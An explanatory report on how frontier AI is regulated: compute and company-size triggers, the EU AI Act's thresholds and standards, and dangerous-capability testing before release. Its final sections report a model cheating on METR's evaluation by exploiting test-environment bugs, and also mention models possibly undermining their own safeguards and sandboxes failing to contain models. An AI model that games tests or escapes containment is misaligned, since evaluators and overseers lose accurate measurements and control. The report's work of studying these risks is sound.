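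Developers may also have reasons not to look very hard for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding one brings legal duties, the law rewards companies for not looking. That would be especially harmful now, when the public depends on the companies for much of what it knows about these risks. Government tests reduce the problem, but under the order developers choose whether to take part.

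Keeping the test secret also makes it harder for developers to plan a launch. A developer can easily estimate its training compute, but it cannot run a classified test on its own model or know how close the model is to the threshold, so it doesn't know whether a government review will come first. There are good reasons for the secrecy. Developers might train their models to do well or badly on published questions, and the questions could show attackers which weaknesses matter most. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers as appropriate, which would help a company more with its next model than with the one it is waiting to release. Practice tasks of similar difficulty would make planning easier without revealing the test.

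The threshold also covers only cyber ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not meet it. Extending the scheme to biology would require another test, run by people with different expertise.

### Regulating the company

Ball, who later worked in the White House's science and technology office, and Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, proposed regulating companies rather than individual models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems.

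Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. American law therefore regulates drugs largely one by one, and many financial firms according to their size and other characteristics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like a financial product, because its safety depends on the developer's continued monitoring and security.

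Some of the dangers they describe do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm that a company failed to protect, and use it to build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems a company uses to check its models. Or a company might have a very capable model with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with plenty of it, which together pose a risk that neither poses alone. A law that examined each model separately could miss all of these dangers.

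If the rules cover the company, regulators also do not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, which is a problem for any scheme modelled on drug approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could report regularly on the abilities it has found in all its models and the precautions it has taken. It could also report any major decision likely to produce a large gain in ability or a serious risk, whether it calls the result a new model or an update.

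An entity-based trigger brings the regulator in earlier than either of the other triggers, because the company's duties do not depend on a particular training run. But it suits continuous supervision better than approval before release, because a law that requires approval must still specify which releases need it, and so must define what counts as a new model. An entity-based law could use the company's size to decide who must report, and compute or test results to decide which models need approval before release.

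One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and that such tricks would be obvious with so few firms involved.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers. In 2024 a company could have trained a frontier model while spending far less than $1 billion that year. Costs at the frontier have risen since, but better algorithms make it cheaper to reproduce last year's abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the largest developers would still need supervision, because new risks are likely to appear there first. They admit they have no very good answer for smaller developers. Strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal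 liberty and might not work without international agreement. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

### Combining triggers

Lawmakers can use one quantity to decide who comes under the law and another to decide what happens next. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a law that would regulate a whole company once it had trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP or spent at least $100 million on compute to train one. SB 1047 required a model to meet both thresholds, after critics pointed out that falling prices would bring ordinary models above 10^26. The cost threshold would have excluded cheap models, including any that turned out to be dangerous.

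Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose using compute and testing to sort AI systems into three tiers, with open access to the least capable and access to the most capable only for vetted organisations. Compute would set the lowest tier a model could receive. Tests for dangerous abilities would matter most in deciding whether it belonged in the most restricted tier, though a system able to act for long periods without supervision could move up even if its test scores were ordinary. When the measures disagreed, the highest tier would apply. An independent body would certify the results, because developers who classify their own models face no outside check and legislatures are slow. Compute could give officials early notice, and testing could then better inform their decision, but the scheme would still miss a small model that nobody thought to test.

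The EU already has a mixed system. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), only one of the criteria for designation concerns compute, and the others include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. The Act also assumes that systemic risk grows with a model's reach, so a biased model with millions of users could pose more risk than a more capable one with very few. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes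 a way to measure reach.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model, even though it was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The argument rests partly on the Act's criteria, which mention biological sequences by name. The Commission would still have to show that the model's abilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models. Designation can therefore cover models that the compute threshold misses, but only after somebody has noticed them and gathered the evidence, by which time they may already be in use.

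The EU also lets developers contest the presumption that puts a model on the list because of its compute. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines require developers to argue from the model's capabilities. Under the Act, they submit these arguments with their notification, so a company that notifies before training has no test results for the finished model and would have to rely on forecasts or on tests of smaller models. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays on the list. A developer whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and needs new reasons.

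Critics also want to change the compute threshold. CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, considers thresholds based on compute alone a significant departure from the Act's original technological neutrality. Erben and colleagues would keep a compute threshold but raise it from 10^25 to 10^26, because the current one covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review the threshold twice a year. Compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, it would take only 17 to 20 months to offset a tenfold increase in the threshold.

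Another suggestion is to set the threshold automatically, for example at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This would keep the list short, but a model could drop off it because a rival had trained a bigger one, even though the first model's abilities had not changed. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since the same dangerous ability takes less compute each year, while a regulator with few staff has reason to raise it. The right direction depends on whether officials mainly want to see what is coming next or to supervise every model with a given ability, because a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

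France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the news service MLex. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The official text still set the threshold at 10^25 on 27 July, days before the rules for these models became enforceable.

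## How European standards are written and gain legal force

The AI Act sets a different order of standards and legal duties for high-risk AI systems than for general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a power grid, lawmakers planned to have standards ready before companies had to comply. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply before there was a harmonised standard to guide them. The standards for high-risk systems were so late that lawmakers postponed the duties for those systems, while the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule.

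### What a standard is worth to a company

The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in broad terms. For example, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and people must be able to oversee it effectively. According to *Making digital regulation work* (2025), lawmakers kept the requirements abstract on purpose, and gave standards a key role because they knew companies would struggle to apply them. A harmonised standard is supposed to specify what a term like "appropriate" means in practice, so that engineers can meet the requirement and inspectors can check that they have.

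Under the European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. This presumption of conformity applies only if the Official Journal has published the standard's reference.

If a company that sells a CV-ranking tool has followed a cited standard on accuracy, an inspector assumes the tool is accurate enough unless there is reason to conclude otherwise. Standards are voluntary, so a company can sell its tool without following one, but it then has to show for itself that the tool is accurate enough.

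Every high-risk system must also go through conformity assessment before sale. Makers of most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, check their own work and sign a declaration. The maker of a system that identifies people by their faces may do the same only if it has followed harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an outside inspector that a national government has authorised. AI built into a product such as a medical device goes through whatever check the law on that product requires. The Act also covers an employer that builds its own CV-ranking tool, from the day it first uses the tool.

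Following a standard may spare a company an outside inspection, but a high-risk system remains high-risk in law. Some manufacturers had hoped otherwise, but Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission rejected that reading in May 2026.

### One standard, from request to citation

Only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, had gained legal force by October 2026. It went through seven steps.

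1. **Request.** In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies through which Europe's national standards institutes work together, for standards on ten subjects. The European Files lists them, from risk management and human oversight to cybersecurity. The deadline was April 2025.
2. **Drafting.** A joint committee of the two bodies, called JTC 21, wrote the text. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. The draft, prEN 18286, was ready in October 2025.
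3. **Public enquiry.** The draft went out for comment on 30 October 2025, and national institutes had 12 weeks to vote on it. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, gives 22 January 2026 as the closing date, which fits the 12 weeks. The law firm CMS gives 27 December. Seventeen partner organisations, among them the European Trade Union Confederation, could also send comments.
4. **Vote.** The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication on 30 July.
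5. **Assessment.** The Commission then checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A standard that fails this check gets no legal force, however many institutes voted for it.
6. **Citation.** On 14 October 2026 the standard's reference appeared in the Official Journal, through a Commission implementing decision.
7. **Presumption.** Since then, the law has presumed that a company following EN 18286 meets Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) calls this a clear legal pathway for makers of high-risk systems.

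For about eleven weeks between the announcement and the citation, a company could follow the finished standard without gaining any presumption from it.

The seven steps took 41 months, while the original deadline had allowed CEN and CENELEC less than two years. European standards take about six years on average, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026), a Romanian report on the Commission's plans to speed them up. If both figures count from the same point, EN 18286 was faster than average, and the Commission's deadline was never realistic.

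The first standard to arrive covers how a company organises itself, which is one of the easier kinds of standard to write. The draft CEN circulated has clauses on identifying the rules that apply, giving managers responsibility, keeping records, checking systems before sale, controlling later changes and reporting serious incidents. In the draft, "quality" means compliance with everything the Act requires of a provider, whereas CMS notes that quality standards are usually aimed at customer satisfaction.

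A standard of this kind requires a company to decide how it will test its CV-ranking tool and to write the decision down. It leaves limits on how often the tool may be wrong to the other standards, which were still in development in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's drafts *prEN 18228:2026* (2026), on risk management, and *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, went out for comment during the year. EN 18286 took almost twelve months to go from public enquiry to citation. At that pace, these two could gain legal force during 2027.

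### Why drafting was slow

The committee started work before the law's text was final. The European Commission sent its request in May 2023, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024. In June 2025, two months after the first deadline had passed, the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final Act.

The committee also had to write much of the material itself. International standards for quality management and for managing AI already existed, and annexes in the draft of EN 18286 match its clauses to those standards. But a company can operate efficiently and satisfy its customers while its software treats other people unfairly. The Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of everyone a system affects, including job applicants who never chose to use it.

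It is hard to write a requirement that anyone can test, and accuracy is an example. If 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable for a job, a tool that rejects all 1,000 is right about 950 of them, so it is 95 per cent accurate but useless. A standard therefore has to specify which mistakes count. It might limit the share of suitable applicants that a tool rejects, but the committee was also writing for software that controls gas valves, where that measure means nothing.

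A robust system keeps working when its inputs change, so the committee has to choose which changes the standard covers. For a hiring tool, these might include an unusual page layout, a CV translated from another language, or hidden text added by an applicant to fool the software. If the standard lists the changes, companies can prepare for only those cases. If it only requires companies to consider reasonable changes, two inspectors may disagree about whether the same tool passes.

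Human oversight is even harder to measure, because the result depends partly on the human. A tester could count how often a recruiter overrules a bad ranking, but a rested recruiter with ten CVs will probably do better than a tired one with three hundred. Requiring a stop button and a training course is much easier. An inspector can confirm that both exist, although neither proves that anybody will notice a mistake. When results are this hard to measure, a committee has good reason to write a design or procedural standard, even if a performance standard would protect people better.

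The standards also depend on each other. The quality-management draft referred readers to an annex of the risk-management standard for more about fundamental rights, but that standard was still a working draft at the time.

Agreement also takes time. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, including Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, which have no vote on the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reported that the two bodies' technical boards adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the work. According to CMS, the boards cut the number of stages before publication and set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. Several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus.

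Their warning matters because consensus is the main justification for letting private bodies write rules with legal effects. Outsiders already found the process hard to follow. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, a complainant preparing a report on AI standards asked the Commission about the process in December 2024 and met officials the next month. The complainant had questions about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC in particular. The Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) on 27 November 2026, six weeks after the first standard gained legal force.

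### How late standards moved the law

Most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. By the autumn of 2025 it was clear that the standards would not be ready. On 19 November the European Commission proposed that the duties begin six months after it confirmed that enough standards and other support were available, or twelve months after for AI in regulated products. If that confirmation never came, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

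Parliament and the governments in the Council dropped the link and kept the two final dates. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies with stand-alone systems could not be certain that they had 16 more months until then, six days before the old deadline.

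The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and to delays by member states in setting up their authorities and their arrangements for conformity assessment. Even with a complete set of standards, some companies would have lacked an inspector. The Omnibus therefore lets notified bodies that already inspect products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months.

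Fixed dates are easier to plan for. Under the Commission's proposal, a company might have had only six months' notice of when its duties began, and the Commission would have had to judge whether the available standards were good enough. But a fixed date does not move if the standards are late again, so in December 2027 companies may again have to choose between complying without standards and asking lawmakers for another delay.

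### Whether the duties should have waited

The main argument for waiting is that a company that builds its own compliance system in 2026 may have to rebuild it if the standard that arrives in 2027 has different requirements. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay is meant to give companies the standards, specifications and guidelines before the requirements begin, so they can turn legal language into everyday procedures. Danish Standards runs the secretariat of JTC 21, so it knows the work well, but it also has an interest in people seeing standards as indispensable. Small companies probably gain most from waiting, since they can't easily pay lawyers to work out what "appropriate" means.

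The first argument against waiting is that it leaves people without the Act's protections. CEN-CENELEC itself says standards matter because failures and biased decisions can ruin lives and deny people essential services. If a faulty tool rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the applicant will lack protections that the Act would have provided from August 2026.

The law also never required companies to use standards, which are one way to comply. A company can keep records, look for risks and put somebody in charge without a standard. The argument for delay is strongest for accuracy and robustness, where nobody had agreed what was enough, and much weaker for record-keeping. Lawmakers could have started the simpler duties on time and postponed the rest, though companies would have had to follow two timetables.

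Companies that will have to follow a standard can help write it, and they may have less reason to finish quickly if a late standard postpones their duties. This can slow the work even if nobody stalls on purpose, because a committee can always find another point to discuss. Fixing the date when the duties begin reduces the problem, as long as companies believe that lawmakers will keep to it.

### Common specifications

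The AI Act allows the Commission to write common specifications when harmonised standards are late, do not meet its request or do too little for fundamental rights (European Union, 2024). Companies that follow these technical rules get the same presumption of conformity as they would under a harmonised standard. If a standard is late because its subject is technically complex, the Commission should take that into account before writing common specifications.

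CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines in 2025, so the Commission could have argued that common specifications were justified. Instead, it asked lawmakers to postpone the duties. Common specifications would have avoided long negotiations among national institutes, and elected politicians could have held the Commission responsible for the result. But officials would have had to answer the same questions about accuracy and oversight with fewer engineers. Companies might also have had to switch to the harmonised standards once those were ready.

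The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) lets machinery makers rely on relevant harmonised standards until the EU has standards or common specifications for high-risk AI in machines.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changing the whole European standards system, which covers fields from batteries to construction. It wants to cut the average time to produce a standard from about six years to four, and to let other standards bodies help in urgent or very specialised cases. According to Prompt Media, companies could also use some interim results to show conformity before a standard was finished. Products would reach the market sooner, but the final standard might differ from the draft a company had built to. Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal. EN 18286 took about three and a half years, which is already less than the proposed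 average.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had still not requested harmonised standards for these duties more than a year later. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice.

Independent experts wrote the code in less than a year, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, and finished it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk, which usually means those above the EU's compute threshold. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI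 signed only the safety and security chapter.

The code was faster to write partly because it did not need the votes of institutes in 34 countries. It also leaves the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, to the developers. Each developer sets its own level, explains its reasoning and assesses its models against that level. A committee writing a performance standard would have had to agree on one level for all developers.

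The Commission has endorsed the code and presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. The European Parliament points out that only harmonised standards bring the presumption of conformity. A signatory can use the code as evidence of compliance, but the Commission does not have to presume that the signatory complies.

Parts of the code are as abstract as the Act. Its eighth commitment requires developers to decide who in the company oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks that it is done properly. Developers must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment using the methods lawyers apply to statutes, and adds a checklist. It was published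 on 28 October 2026, almost 15 months after the duties began.

### What developers send, and when

The Act and the code's safety chapter set deadlines for the information that developers of systemic-risk models must send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

| When | What the developer sends | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The model meets the compute threshold, or the developer learns that it will | A notification | Two weeks |
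| The developer has adopted its safety and security framework, due four weeks after the notification | The framework, which explains how it will assess and limit risks | Five business days |
| The developer releases the model | A model report, with test results, safeguards and the reasons for considering the risks acceptable | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts an interim report |
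| The model stays among the developer's most capable | An updated report | At least every six months |
| A serious incident occurs | A first report | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

This timetable does not require the developer to wait for an answer. Suppose a company finishes a model in June and releases it in September. The AI Office may have had the framework since the spring, but it may not receive the model report until the day the first customers get access, or in some cases three weeks later. The company can sell the model even if nobody at the Office opens the report, whereas approval regulation would keep the model off the market until the regulator approved it.

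The Office still learns from the early documents who is responsible for a model and what the developer has promised to test. Officials can ask questions before release, and a sensible developer will probably answer, because the same officials can act against it afterwards.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not fine developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission said it would treat signatories still putting the code into practice as acting in good faith. Fines became available on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

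There is little public record so far of the Commission using these powers. Developers may be complying, investigations may still be confidential, or the AI Office may have too few staff to open many. Lawmakers seem to have worried about understaffing, because the Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the Office adequate money and enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Office now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from another company in the same group. For those systems, it can carry out inspections, make a company's commitments legally binding and impose fines. When a national authority asks the Office to act, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

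The Commission must check a system before release in one narrow case. If a system under the Office's supervision needs an outside conformity assessment, the Commission is responsible for that assessment, and the company cannot sell the system in the EU until it passes. The assessment covers the finished system, and the developer may already have released the underlying model to others.

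## What tests before release can show

Under the EU's code, developers report their test results. Approval regulation would also let officials refuse a model because of those results. In both cases, somebody has to judge how much the tests prove.

### From a feared harm to a decision

Developers call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations and begin them by choosing a harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for dangerous abilities, sets five criteria for the abilities the company tracks most closely. The ability must have a plausible route to the harm, and tests must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI tracks abilities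 related to chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research.

Developers set no threshold for a danger that nobody can measure. OpenAI keeps a separate list of abilities that need more study, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards.

Testers can't have a model cause a real epidemic, so they use tasks that stand in for the harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such tests for chemical and biological weapons. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. Experts and non-experts worked through weapons scenarios with the model, and the experts rated its help from 0 to 4. Automated tests gave it virology problems, and Anthropic decided in advance what score it would consider notable. Teams of biologists also used the model to plan how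 to defend a crop against an imaginary engineered disease, which requires similar skills but has a harmless purpose.

The next step, which testers call elicitation, is to get the model's best performance. A model that refuses to answer can look just like one that doesn't know the answer. Anthropic therefore ran many of these tests on an earlier version with the safeguards removed, though even that version occasionally refused. Anthropic also gave the testers web search and research tools.

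Testers also attack the version that customers will use, with its safeguards on, to estimate how likely those safeguards are to fail. Tests without safeguards estimate how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards.

Anthropic then compared the results with its thresholds. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the threshold of 0.80. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, on which experts had averaged about 0.22. It fell far short of the threshold on another test, which Anthropic plans to drop because it doubts that the scores reflect what would work in practice. The biology experts gave the model a median rating of 2, which means that it saves an expert a meaningful amount of time. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but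 a third expert gave it 0.

Anthropic decided to treat the model as able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It also decided, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This second decision rested largely on judgements that the model had few original ideas, planned poorly and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. The crop exercise gave some evidence against that decision, because the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general biologists using the same model. But the exercise had only five teams and one task, so its evidence was also limited.

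### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each define two levels for the dangers in the table.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (hacking) | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of important software flaws | Secures the model against theft, adds safeguards against misuse before outside release, and adds safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
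| OpenAI, Critical (hacking) | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | Halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security for this level |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Blocks dangerous requests as they arrive, controls who gets exemptions, pays people to report flaws, and protects the model from theft |
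| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon of this kind | Judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short, but still restricts some advanced biology research |

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still preparing, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model at the same level, to paying users and developers, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

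Crossing the highest threshold therefore led to stronger safeguards and a release. OpenAI's rules allow this because they require a halt only until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which it sets itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay criticizing the 2025 rules, had already objected that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical abilities and had said little about how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

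Developers can also change their thresholds. OpenAI once promised not to release a model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's revised rules let it consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the rules again after the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic has also changed its CB-2 threshold. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database tracking companies' terms, the old wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires a model to be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist. That sounds harder to reach. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, which may be fair because the new version is easier to test. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether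 a change clarifies a threshold or relaxes it when the company that sets the threshold also measures the model.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make n attempts to get a dangerous answer past a safeguard, and the safeguard holds every time. Let p be the true chance that it fails on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

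(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 attempts without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. If users make 100,000 such attempts on the public version, 1,000 would get through at that rate. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about 3 million attempts without a failure. Makers of automated vehicles face the same problem when they count test miles. The approximation is rough for very few attempts, and the exact formula, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives 26 per cent for ten attempts.

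Even this bound is optimistic. Three hundred slight variations on ten questions are not independent attempts, and may give the tester little more information than the original ten. The bound also applies only to the kinds of attempt that testers made, and an attacker looks for one they missed. Once somebody finds a method that works, others can copy it, so the failure rate in use may be far higher than in the test.

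### Ten attempts on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later saved version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

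An exact 95 per cent interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with such results. For 3 successes in 10 independent attempts, it is 6.7 to 65.2 per cent. At a true rate of 6.7 per cent, three or more successes would occur only one time in forty, and at 65.2 per cent, three or fewer would be equally rare. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is 26.2 to 87.8 per cent.

The two intervals overlap so much that these results alone can't show that the newer checkpoint was better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Better evidence comes from AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", where the newer checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and no earlier model had succeeded. Epoch AI also found a large gap between an early version of Mythos Preview and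 the one that went to outside partners in April. Some people had thought the model was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they were using results from the early version.

Ten attempts were enough to show that Mythos Preview could complete the attack. Its exact success rate may matter little to an attacker who can keep trying.

An attacker may not get many attempts on a real network, because a failed one could alert the defenders. AISI's test network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

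The failures on "Cooling Tower" proved much less than the successes on "The Last Ones". The network represents an industrial site, but the earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the test did not show what it could do with the industrial equipment. Even ten failures in ten attempts would have been compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 per cent. The newer checkpoint succeeded, so a regulator that had taken the earlier failures as proof of inability would have had to reconsider.

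### Weak elicitation and tests that run out

A dangerous model can look harmless if a test gives it too little computing power. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated networks, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. For its shorter hacking tasks, AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. The low limit makes sense for that purpose, but a test meant to rule out a dangerous ability should give the model whatever resources a serious attacker would.

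Testing a model at full strength is itself risky. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the Hugging Face incident showed that the company could not rely on sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, to contain its most capable models. OpenAI now believes frontier models should be trained without live internet access. Stricter isolation protects the public but makes test conditions less like those a model will face after release.

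Models can also become too capable for a test to measure. AISI uses its shorter tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task takes human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80 per cent time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Only six of the tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. AISI could tell that the model had beaten the earlier trend but could not measure its limit. Tasks that one model always completes can still show that the next model is capable, but not how much more capable it is.

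Developers also face an awkward decision when a test is saturated, meaning that many models can pass it. In a test of running an online influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. That is scientifically reasonable, but lawmakers would have to decide whether a developer can release a model after an inconclusive result.

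On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders called for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the thresholds would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, so it does not depend on a list of dangerous tasks.

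Perplexity measures the result of training, so it would reflect a better algorithm that a compute threshold misses. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories would struggle to compare perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

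### One model, three scores

METR, a research non-profit, gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task did not allow.

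METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as "nearly seven full-time human work weeks".

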